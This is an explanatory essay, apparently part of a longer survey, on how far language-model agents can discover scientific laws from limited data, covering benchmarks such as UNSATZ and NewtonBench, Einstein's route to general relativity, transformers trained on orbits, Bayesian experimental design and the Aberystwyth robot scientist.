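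A separate score, which covers scientific validity, such as whether a quantity that can't be negative stays positive, was only weakly related to fit. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of submissions to the same problem, the better-fitting submission was also the more valid in 53.6% of cases, where 50% would mean no relation. They counted ties in validity as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50%. If 90% of the pairs had tied and the rest had all agreed, the figure would have been only 55%. Agreement rose to 66.4% where one submission fitted much better than the other.

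For a problem about how gold absorbs neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the formula with the best fit. But the formula contained a second peak that the data don't show, and it failed most of the validity checks.

A problem about the proton shows how a good fit to very few data can mislead. The agent, GPT-5.4-mini, had 37 measurements of a quantity that reflects how electric charge is distributed inside the proton, each divided by the value from a standard formula. They covered momentum transfers (a measure of how hard an electron hits the proton) from 0.007 to 1.83, while the held-out measurements ran from 2.07 to 5.85. The agent tried several formulas, which all fitted the 37 measurements with a typical error of about 0.012, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02.

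The agent couldn't tell from the data which formula was right, so it chose one that starts at 1 and declines smoothly. This formula passed every validity check and had the third-best fit of the 14 models, but it was worse than the published formula. Eight models scored zero for fit on this problem, and seven of them had full marks for validity.

Agents often submitted a worse formula than one they had already tried. For 66 of the real-data problems, Huang and colleagues reconstructed the formulas each agent had fitted and scored them on the held-out data. The best formula beat the submitted one by an average of 14 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4-mini, but by only 3 or 4 points for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Several models of different strength had tried equally good formulas, but the weaker models submitted worse ones.

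Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the researchers used data the agent never saw to pick the best formula. GPT-5.4-mini could not have determined from its own data which of its proton formulas would hold at 5.85. But all the models had the same data, so missing information can't explain why the gap was so much smaller for GPT-6. GPT-6 seems to have been better at judging its own candidates, perhaps because it had learned more about how such quantities behave.

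Running a weak model many times doesn't make up for its poor ability to choose among its own answers. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini attempt each problem 20 times and then choose one of its answers. Going from five attempts to 20 improved the best available answer by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, but the answer the model chose improved by less than two points on either measure. When it chose among five answers, 60% of the time another of the five was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

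### How little data the tests really involve

None of these scores measures how few observations a model needs. An agent on NewtonBench can take 200 readings, and it gets the same mark whether it finds the law after 15 or after 150. The ten queries permitted in SciLaws-Bench's simulators usually allow about as many different measurement points as the original training data contained. *DiscoverPhysics* comes closer to measuring this because it compares different numbers of rounds, but each round can return many positions along several paths. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) looks specifically for ways to find laws with fewer measurements.

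The tests also supply information that a scientist would have to discover. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the agent which variables are relevant. If three variables out of 20 matter, there are 1,140 ways to choose them, so knowing which three provides about 10 bits of information. It helps even more that someone has already thought of the right variables and built instruments to measure them. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gives less guidance. It starts with a simulated room containing three balls and a decorative tile, and changes one law of physics in each of 14 further scenes.

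Using language models as judges adds some uncertainty to the scores. Five experts checked a sample of the structure scores in SciLaws-Bench. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, exactly matched the experts' combined verdict in 66.7% of cases and was within one level in 98.5%. The experts disagreed with one another about as much. This level of agreement is good enough for average scores, but only the top level counts as complete recovery, so a difference of one level can decide whether a law is included in the 42% that GPT-6 recovered completely.

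In *DiscoverPhysics*, the explanations were judged by an older Claude model, which might have favoured Claude Opus 4.7. But it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher at three of the four round limits, so a strong bias is unlikely. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) instead scores forecasts of experiments that the agent hasn't seen. This tests a law under new conditions, and nobody has to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. A wrong law can still pass if it predicts nearly the same results as the right one for those experiments.

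## Whether failures come from missing data or from missing ideas

An agent may submit a wrong law because it lacked the data to find the right one, or because it had the data but never thought of the right equation. Scores on DiscoverPhysics and SciLaws-Bench don't separate these two kinds of failure. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can at least partly separate them. The name comes from "ansatz", the physicists' word for a trial form of a solution, which here means the whole structure of a law, including any variables that nobody can measure.

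### Eighty systems with priced experiments

The benchmark has 80 simulated systems from 20 areas, such as ecology, chemical reactions and networks. A generator draws each system's equations from a private random seed, so an agent can't have memorised them. In one ecology system, two populations each grow on a hidden resource that the other uses up. The agent sees readings of the populations and has to work out that the resources exist.

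1. The agent reads a description of what it can measure and control, what each experiment costs and how much it may spend. Some of the measured signals may be useless.
2. It buys experiments. In the ecology systems, watching a standard run costs 1 or 2 units, holding a population fixed for a while costs 6 to 9, and reading one hidden variable at one moment costs 15 to 40. The budgets range from 144 to 243 units.
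3. It proposes a structure, written as a short program, and the benchmark's software fits the constants. All agents use the same fitting software, so differences between them don't come from how well they fit.
4. It submits a final program, which has to predict experiments the agent never saw.

These hidden tests start the system outside the range the agent could ordinarily explore, interfere with it in unfamiliar ways, or run it for much longer, often ten times as long. For systems without randomness, an agent passes if its average error on even the hardest group of tests is below a tenth of the system's own variation.

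GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT solved 39 and Claude 31, while older methods, including SINDy and PySR, together solved 14. The older methods couldn't choose their own experiments, but they received up to three data sets per system, including the data GPT had collected.

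A system counts as solved if a program predicts it well, even if the program doesn't match the system's exact law. Of the 230 programs that passed, only six had the same terms as the true equations, and 105 lacked a function, such as an exponential or a sine, that the true equations contain.

### Fitting the true structure to the agents' data

The nine agents failed in 490 of their 720 investigations. For every investigation, failed or successful, Ji and colleagues used the fitting software to fit the true structure's constants to the data the agent had obtained, then ran the hidden tests on the result.

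| Result with the true structure | Failed investigations | Successful investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 268 (55%) | 140 (61%) |
| Passes only if the fit starts from the true constants | 180 (37%) | 84 (37%) |
| Data don't determine the constants | 42 (9%) | 6 (3%) |

In the 268 cases, the agent had enough data to fit the right structure but didn't propose an adequate one. The 180 cases are harder to classify because the data contained enough information about the constants, but all six of the software's starting guesses led to poor values. An agent that had proposed the right structure might have abandoned it after seeing a bad fit. Better starting guesses or a longer search could have helped, and more data weren't strictly necessary. The data were inadequate only in the remaining 42 cases.

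Ji and colleagues also swapped data between agents. In systems that GPT had solved, its structures passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to the failed agents' data, while the failed agents' structures passed in 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT's data. These fits could start from the constants submitted with each structure, which carry some information from the original data. When the fits used only random starts, the counts fell to 136 and 7, still a large difference.

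Neither comparison proves that a better reasoner would have found the law from the same data. Data may be good enough to fit a known structure but not to distinguish it from other structures, as with the galaxies. Of the 321 working programs that failed on systems without randomness, 163 matched their own data with a typical error below a tenth of the variation, so the agents had little sign that these programs were wrong. In some of the 268 failures, several structures may therefore have fitted the data about equally well.

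### Finding the variables but not the equations

Agents do worse on systems with hidden variables, but having to infer that those variables exist explains only a small part of the gap. When the researchers reran 18 of these systems with every hidden variable recorded, four agents (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash) solved 17 of 72 investigations, compared with 8 when the variables were hidden. The same agents had solved 45 of 60 on comparable systems that never had hidden variables. The equations themselves must therefore have been harder to find in the systems with hidden variables.

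Getting the number of hidden variables right didn't help either. On these 18 systems, programs with the right number passed in 8 of 69 cases and the others in 11 of 93, about 12% for both.

GPT and DeepSeek both found all 16 connections in a network of twelve nodes. GPT made the influence of one node on another proportional to tanh(d), where d is the difference between their values. This function is close to d when d is small but never exceeds 1. GPT's error was 0.094, just low enough to pass. DeepSeek made the influence proportional to d and had an error of 0.97.

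In ordinary runs of these networks, nodes start within 0.2 of zero, so the largest starting difference d is 0.4. At that difference, tanh(d) is 0.38, which is close to the 0.4 given by DeepSeek's formula, which uses d itself. In the hidden tests, nodes can start as far as 1.2 from zero. At a difference of 2.4, tanh(d) is only 0.98, so DeepSeek's formula makes the influence more than twice as strong. Agents could also request wider runs with differences of up to 1.4, where the formulas give 0.89 and 1.4. The agent therefore had to find the right connections and also suspect that a relationship that looked linear might curve at larger differences.

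### A better fit that predicted worse

An agent can make its law worse by fitting it more closely to the data. In an ecology system, DeepSeek collected eight runs and revised its program until the error on them was 76% lower than for its first version. On the hidden tests, the error rose from 0.29 to 126.

The first program had a term, −0.054b³, that kept the second population, b, from growing forever. The revision replaced it, and at the lowest feed rate the equation became

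rate of change of b = −0.427b + 0.441b².

Below b = 0.97, the first term is larger and the population shrinks. Above that value, the population grows faster and faster, and one starting at 1.2 would become infinite after about four time units. DeepSeek's runs at the lowest feed rate never reached 0.97, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. An ordinary run in these ecology systems can start a population at up to 1.25, so one more run at the lowest feed rate, using less than a tenth of the budget, could have exposed it.

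The agent had also modelled a useless signal. One of its three signals was a delayed copy of the second population. Every hidden variable in DeepSeek's programs served to reproduce that signal, and none represented a resource. Across the systems with useless signals, 115 of 127 final programs predicted at least one such signal.

In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final program predicted worse than an earlier one. Only seven of these declines turned a solved system into a failure. In most of the others, the earlier program wasn't good enough to pass either. The agents could have caught many of these declines by testing their programs on held-out data, preferably from outside the range they had fitted.

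If the agents mainly lacked ideas, giving them a correct one should help. Ji and colleagues tested this on pairs of systems that share a mechanism, such as a particular form of saturation. Agents that started with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 investigations, compared with 5 of 64 for agents that started without one. On control systems that lacked the shared mechanism, the two groups solved 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. A correct mechanism therefore helped where it applied, but most agents that had one still failed to build the rest of the law around it.

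### Why the benchmark can't show how often science lacks data

The main reservation about these results is that the benchmark practically guarantees enough data. A procedure that knows each system's true structure first looks for the set of experiments that lets it fit the constants with the smallest budget. The agent then gets two and a half to four times that budget. The generator also discards any system for which a sensible mix of experiments using the whole budget would not provide enough data.

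The benchmark's design therefore largely explains why only 9% of failures came from inadequate data. The figure shows that agents often fail when data are plentiful, but it doesn't measure how often real scientists run out of data, because they also face problems that the benchmark discards for needing too large a budget. Within the benchmark's range, a larger budget made little difference. GPT solved 23 of the 40 systems with the smaller multiples and 25 of the 40 with the larger ones. To find out how much data a better reasoner can save, someone would have to repeat the tests with budgets close to the minimum.

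The agents also had help with ideas. Every true law was a program in a language they knew, built from a fixed set of functions, so they only had to combine the functions correctly. Some discoveries in physics required ideas that nobody had yet thought of using.

### The evidence Einstein had by 1915

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses general relativity as an example of such a discovery. Einstein had several pieces of evidence for it:

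- Experiments had failed to detect any change in the speed of light as the Earth moved, which fitted his special theory of relativity of 1905.
- In Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, forces act through fields, whereas Newton's gravity acts directly at a distance.
- A body's resistance to acceleration (its inertial mass) and the pull of gravity on it (its gravitational mass) are proportional. Newton had confirmed this to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion.
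- Mercury's orbit turned slightly more than Newton's theory could explain.

Mercury's orbit was the only known misfit with Newton's theory, and it was weaker evidence for general relativity in particular than it looks. Einstein calculated that the orbit should turn by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, and astronomers had estimated 45, give or take 5. Newton's theory with only the known planets predicts no extra turning, so the estimate favours Einstein's theory over it by about 58 bits. But a hidden planet like the one Le Verrier had proposed could account for almost any amount. If every amount from 0 to 100 arcseconds is equally likely under that explanation, the estimate favours general relativity by a factor of only about 7, or 3 bits. Searches for such a planet had also failed, which was further evidence against it.

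The match between the two kinds of mass was more precise. Newton's theory doesn't require it, so by Good's rule of thumb, a match to one part in a billion gives about 30 bits of evidence for any theory that does. However, a follower of Newton could gain as much by assuming that the two masses match, which takes only a few bits to state. Physicists had made that assumption for two centuries before Einstein treated the match as something to explain.

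Einstein needed no new measurements to complete general relativity. He spent the early years mainly on finding the right principles. In 1907 he had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and by 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks. His friend Marcel Grossmann then helped him with the mathematics of curved spaces. In 1913 they came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein spent the next two years correcting this mathematical mistake, and he presented the final equations on 25 November 1915. Confirmation from the bending of starlight near the Sun came later.

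Zahavy concludes that the bottleneck in developing general relativity was choosing the axioms. A modern language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might have caught his 1913 mistake. But a program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error in Newton's theory, and might have explained the little that remained by adding a hidden planet. Zahavy therefore considers language models "structurally incapable" of proposing the new axioms.

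The history supports the first conclusion much better than the second, which the paper doesn't test directly with an experiment. The argument about prediction errors applies to programs that accept only small improvements in fit, like the pendulum search that got stuck at c + L. It doesn't rule out a program that looks for contradictions between successful theories, and Zahavy grants that an AI could plausibly find the contradiction between Newton's and Maxwell's. Einstein's example also doesn't show that ideas can replace data altogether, because he relied on decades of experiments with light and electricity, and an observer couldn't get those results from three frames of a falling apple.

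### Models trained only on old text

One way to test Zahavy's claim is to train a model only on text written up to a certain date and see whether it makes a later discovery. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested such a test in February 2026. The model would learn from text up to 1911 and then try to discover general relativity. Asking an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911 isn't enough, because pretending doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

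The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla described two things to the model: the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which links acceleration with gravity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It failed most of the time, and often it only imitated the style of old physics texts.

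Hla's model had more help than a physicist in 1900 had. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes extra training on observations that conflict with the physics of the time, such as radioactive decay. Someone who knew the later theories chose these observations, but recognising which ones mattered was part of the original achievement.

However, the model was weak by current standards. It learned from 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas current models learn from trillions. A related model, *GPT-1905*, learned from about 40 billion tokens and has 3.3 billion parameters. A model of that size trained on modern text might reason just as badly about an unfamiliar experiment, so we can't tell from the failure whether the knowledge of 1900 was sufficient.

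*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. The researchers tested whether such models could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt, although their training text predates digital computers. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some of the problems. The researchers also ran the test on models of the same design trained on modern text. Tests of scientific discovery need a similar comparison to separate the effect of old knowledge from the effect of a weak model.

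They also need a check for leaks. Levine and colleagues call models of this type "contamination-free by construction", but 张 reports that theirs sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, and that old documents can have wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a check based on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall events from after its cutoff, later text has probably got into its training data. A few misdated pages could spoil the general relativity test.

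### A network that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Simulated observations let researchers control exactly what a model has seen. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted a planet's next position very accurately, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is.

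To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, researchers trained it further on examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force in new cases. They then used PySR to look for a formula linking these predictions to the masses and the distance. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong, including one, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), that doesn't depend on distance.

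A much simpler method, which predicts from the two most similar examples, led PySR to the right law all five times. This method was given the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly. As with the failed agents in Unsatz, the examples were sufficient for a method that already had the right description of the system.

This comparison was slightly unfair to the network, because the simpler method was given the planet's mass, and the orbit of a light planet reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses, but its formula for the force was still wrong.

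In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. The codes were random at first, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

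They also limited how many past positions the network could see. For short time steps, Newton's mechanics gives

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

This is the calculation that gave the apple's acceleration from three frames, rearranged to predict the third. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration from where the planet is, which amounts to learning the law of force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The researchers measured how accurately they could read each quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

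| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Kepler's ellipse correctly describes the orbit of a single planet, so data on orbits alone did not favor Newton's law over Kepler's. The two laws would give different predictions if, for instance, a second planet passed close by.

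This reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, but not that it can discover the law unaided. Its simulations were simpler than the original ones, with a single sun of fixed mass and a single time step. The network didn't output an equation, and the researchers could find the force inside it only because they knew what to look for. They also chose to use two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics requires no more.

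## How much choosing the experiments saves

The networks trained on orbits could not choose their data. A reasoner that chooses its own experiments may need much less data. How much less depends on the candidate laws, the available experiments and the noise.

### Expected information gain

Before running an experiment, one can work out how much each possible outcome would reveal and take the average. This average is called the expected information gain, and the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced it in 1956. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe it as the most common basis for choosing experiments and typically the one that works best.

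Let H stand for uncertainty in bits, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities. Then

expected information gain = H(law) − average H(law) once the outcome is in.

Suppose eight laws are equally likely, so the uncertainty H is 3 bits. If four of them predict "yes" on a noiseless test and four predict "no", either result leaves four laws, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The test therefore yields 1 bit, and three tests that each halve the remaining laws are enough to identify the law.

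Now take a test that only one law passes. One time in eight the answer is "yes", which settles the matter and yields 3 bits. Seven times in eight it is "no", which leaves seven laws and yields only 0.19 bits. The average is

1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits.

If each test rules out half the remaining laws, finding the right one among eight takes three tests. Checking the laws one by one isn't much worse, at 4.4 tests on average. With a million laws, however, halving takes about 20 tests, while checking one by one takes about 500,000 on average.

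The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to calculate:

expected information gain = H(outcome) − average H(outcome) for someone who knows the true law.

A good experiment therefore has an outcome that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if one knew the law. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with made-up numbers for a game of guessing a celebrity. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty now and would have 0.17 if one knew who the person was, so the question scores 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is almost as uncertain now, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who the person is hardly helps to predict it, so the question scores 0.01 bits.

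Noise reduces the information each test gives. Suppose a test splits the candidate laws evenly but gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Even someone who knows the law then faces 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the result. Subtracting that from the 1 bit a noiseless test would give leaves 0.19 bits, so finding one law among eight takes at least 16 tests on average.

### Choosing as you go or all at once

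In a sequential design, the reasoner chooses each experiment after seeing the previous results, while in a batch design it chooses them all beforehand. For the eight laws, a batch can work just as well if every possible split is available. For example, if the laws are numbered from 000 to 111 in binary, three tests that each reveal one digit will identify the law, and all three can be chosen in advance.

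Real experiments rarely allow every split. Suppose the eight laws differ only in the melting point they give for a wax, from 51 to 58 degrees, and each test holds a sample at a chosen temperature to see whether it melts. A sequential design starts between 54 and 55 degrees, moves up or down depending on the result, and finishes in three tests. A batch needs seven tests, one in each gap, because two neighbouring laws predict different results only between their melting points. With a thousand possible melting points, a sequential design needs 10 tests and a batch needs 999. However, the batch takes only one round, which matters when each round takes days.

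The usual sequential method picks the experiment with the highest immediate expected gain, updates the probabilities and repeats, but this isn't always best. Suppose a meter would settle which of two laws is right, but there is an even chance that somebody connected it backwards. Neither reading the meter nor checking the wiring reveals anything about the law by itself, but doing both settles the question. A rule that counts only the next step's information about the law would instead choose a third test that yields a tenth of a bit. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) and *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) therefore treat the whole series of experiments as one planning problem. The batch and one-step methods are simplified versions of it. Planning ahead requires far more computation.

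### When the true law isn't on the list

All these calculations average over the candidate laws. If the true law isn't among them, the method selects experiments that best distinguish the wrong laws from one another.

The falling stone shows how badly this can go when the assumed form is wrong. Someone convinced that distance has the form a + bt will learn a and b most precisely from readings at the two ends of the range, say 0 and 2 seconds. The stone has fallen 0 and 20 metres at those times, which s = 10t fits perfectly. At one second this law gives 10 metres and the true distance is 5, but the method takes no reading there. Over the whole two seconds, the line is typically off by 3.7 metres. The best line through readings spread evenly over the range is typically off by 1.5 metres, and those readings would also have shown that the true relation is curved.

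*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports simulations in which chosen experiments reduced the error faster than random ones when the assumed type of law was right, but led to worse predictions than random ones when it was wrong.

Newer systems use a language model to extend the list of candidate laws. The program in *Model Discovery Agent* checks its best candidate against the data and uses the language model to propose more when the fit is poor. In one simulated chemical reaction, it added candidates after the 6th and 15th experiments, and the error dropped sharply once it adopted a law from the second group.

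In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for new candidate laws after every experiment and tell it where the current ones fit badly. Their program chooses experiments by the sum of the information gained about the law's structure and about its parameters. They give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching elsewhere on the enzyme. In the standard equations, when that molecule is scarce, a dose that halves the reaction rate under one explanation also halves it under the other. When the molecule is very plentiful, it crowds out a competing drug and the rate returns to normal, but a drug attached elsewhere still halves the rate.

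With Claude Opus 5.5 proposing the laws, the program ended with a lower prediction error than other methods using the same model on all four benchmarks, including NewtonBench. It also did better when it sought both kinds of information than when it sought only one. But the other methods differed in how they fitted laws as well as in how they chose experiments, so the program's lead over them doesn't measure how much good choices save.

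### Interventions

Some laws make the same predictions about everything an observer can see, and differ only in what they predict when someone intervenes. Passive data can't distinguish such laws, however long the recording.

Suppose two quantities x and y both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. x might cause y, so that y = 0.8x plus noise, or y might cause x, so that x = 0.8y plus noise. If the variation follows a bell curve, the two laws predict exactly the same data, so even a billion observations would provide no information about which is right.

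Now suppose an experimenter forces x to be 3. If x drives y, then y will be around 2.4, give or take 0.6. If y drives x, forcing x has no effect on y, which stays around 0, give or take 1. A single trial gives an expected 3.1 nats of evidence for the right law if x is the cause, and 8.4 nats if y is.

With more variables, the number of experiments needed also depends on how many variables the experimenter changes at once. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that, for N variables, randomising one at a time can take N − 1 experiments to find every causal link. Randomising many at once, independently of one another, takes at most log₂N + 1. For 1,024 variables, this cuts the worst case from 1,023 experiments to 11. The proof assumes no hidden variables and no feedback loops. The figures are numbers of experimental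 set-ups, each of which may need many readings.

### The robot scientist

In the best-known early test with real experiments, a team led by Ross King at Aberystwyth built a robot to work out which genes code for which enzymes in a well-studied part of yeast metabolism. The robot took strains with one gene missing, added one or two chemicals to their food, and recorded whether they grew. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* reports 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days. The team limited the robot to five rounds, or ten days.

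The program estimated the total cost of running each possible experiment and any that would still be needed afterward, then ran the one with the lowest total. It estimated the later cost by multiplying the average price of the other experiments by the bits of uncertainty likely to remain. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this method cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

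Those are savings in the cost of experiments, not in their number. The nine chemicals had relative prices from 10 to 9,375, and a random choice included the most expensive one a fifth of the time. Removing that chemical would have cut the average price of a random experiment from about 2,100 to 270. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) reports that the program was also significantly faster than the other two strategies. But every run stopped after five rounds, so the test could not have shown more than a fivefold saving in rounds.

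Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, quotes the team's finding that the best of nine graduate computer scientists and biologists needed about as many rounds of experiments as the robot. For five of the eight genes, no choice of experiments could narrow the answer further than a group of two to four enzymes, because the laboratory lacked the chemicals needed to tell them apart.

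Adam, the successor that later became famous as the robot scientist, started work at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that it tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce certain enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. Adam used about 6.7 million measurements of yeast growth to do this, so it is not an example of learning from little data. King and colleagues had expected this, because "a complicated message cannot be sent using a few bits".

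Adam also got one gene wrong because it didn't have the right hypothesis to test. Tests with 11 chemicals supported its hypothesis that the gene codes for an enzyme called glutaminase. But the gene is known to code for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam's model of yeast didn't include that kind of regulation.

### Language models that choose what to ask

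*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in ten simulated settings, such as the spread of a disease or a person's choices between money now and money later. The models ran up to ten experiments in each setting, and the researchers compared the expected information gain of each chosen experiment with that of the best of 100 random ones. Of the six models, GPT-4o came closest to matching the best random experiments, but all six struggled with some settings.

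Poor experiments were only part of the problem. Telling the models what they were studying often made their predictions worse, sometimes because they made a strong assumption and kept it when the data contradicted it. A version that wrote statistical models wasn't reliably better, because it tended to fit straight lines when it had little data. These results are for old models, and Yuh and colleagues' program with Claude Opus 5.5 did well on the same benchmark.

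Choudhury and colleagues used the game of 20 Questions to separate the choice of question more clearly from the rest of the task. Their program has a language model list possible answers and discards those that conflict with earlier replies. It then proposes several questions and calculates the expected information gain of each. The table gives the percentage of 100 targets that GPT-4o identified in each category.

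| How the program chose a question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asked one | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model picked the proposal it judged most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Most even split of the possible answers | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Highest calculated information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The second and fourth rows used the same way of generating questions and possible answers, so the difference between them comes from replacing the model's judgement with a calculation. But the calculation depended on a good list of possible answers. When the researchers stopped discarding answers that conflicted with earlier replies, the success rates fell from 93, 86 and 64% to 25, 52 and 19%.

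20 Questions fixes the number of questions and measures success, so these figures don't directly show how many questions are saved. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, which may judge questions better.

### Nine measurements instead of twenty or forty

*Explore, Then Commit* (October 2026) counted measurements in 576 attempts at NewtonBench's altered physics laws by two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1. In the new procedure, a program first takes a few standard readings. The model then proposes laws, and the program takes further readings where those laws disagree most, a rough substitute for expected information gain. Finally, the model writes a law in a fresh session that contains only the data and any draft. The table shows the results on medium-difficulty laws for agents that could run code.

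| Model and procedure | Readings per attempt | Prediction error (log scale) | Right structure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary agent | 22.5 | 2.51 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, new procedure | 8.6 | 0.20 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary agent | 43.0 | 0.63 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1, new procedure | 8.9 | 0.15 | 43.1% |

The procedure used fewer readings for all 12 laws. Its advantage in finding the right structure was much less consistent across laws, and for GPT-4.1 it came from only two of them.

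Choosing the readings carefully explains little of this. The averages for the new procedure include a version that chose its later readings at random, and it did nearly as well. With GPT-4.1-mini, it found 9 of 24 laws, compared with 10 for each of two methods that scored disagreement. With GPT-4.1, it found 11, against 10 for each. It also needed about the same number of readings, 9.0 and 9.2. Its predictions were somewhat less accurate, with errors of 0.26 and 0.21, compared with 0.12 to 0.19 for the scoring methods.

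Some of the saving came from the rules. After the standard readings, the new procedure could take at most four at a time, while the ordinary agents could request as many as they liked. The study didn't test an ordinary agent with the same cap, so nobody knows how many of the 22 or 43 readings the ordinary agents took were needed.

In the new procedure, the program also fitted the law's exponents for the model. If a law is a product of powers of three inputs, four well-placed readings without noise are enough to determine its constant and all three exponents, and the standard readings were of this kind. On average, the standard readings made up nearly four of the 8.6 readings, so the selection rules determined only about five. All the readings were noiseless, and the procedure would have needed more with noise.

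### The size of the saving and its ceiling

Choosing experiments at random works well when most of them are informative. Suppose there are a million equally likely laws, and each random test rules out roughly half of them. Twenty perfectly chosen tests are enough to identify the law. After 27 random tests, the chance that any wrong law remains is less than 1%, so choosing perfectly saves only about a quarter of the tests. NewtonBench is probably close to this case, because without noise almost any new reading distinguishes one exponent from another.

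Choosing the experiments saves a lot when informative ones are rare, for example when each test can rule out only one law, or when the laws differ only under conditions that a random experiment seldom produces. The invented worlds of DiscoverPhysics may have been more like this, since the two strongest models there did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones.

Experiments so far support a saving of a few times, mostly measured for whole procedures rather than for the choice of experiments alone. The robot scientist spent a third as much as a simple, thrifty strategy. *Explore, Then Commit* reduced the number of readings by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8 on the laws in the table, but choosing the readings did not clearly contribute. Neither study shows a hundredfold reduction in the number of experiments, though one is mathematically possible if each experiment splits the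 remaining laws evenly and the alternative is to check them one by one.

When an experiment has a fixed number of possible results, its expected gain can't exceed H(outcome), the uncertainty about the result, however well the experiment is chosen. This is because the quantity subtracted in the second form of the formula can't be negative in that case. For a yes-or-no test, the limit is at most 1 bit. If an experimenter already chooses yes-or-no tests that split the laws evenly, a superintelligence can't choose better ones. It could then use fewer tests only if it had a better prior or an instrument that gave more than a yes or a no.

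## Where experiments set the pace of science

Even a perfectly chosen experiment takes time to run, but mathematics needs no experiments or observations. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves credit for the method. A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mistakes can be found that quickly because checking a proof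 requires no further data.

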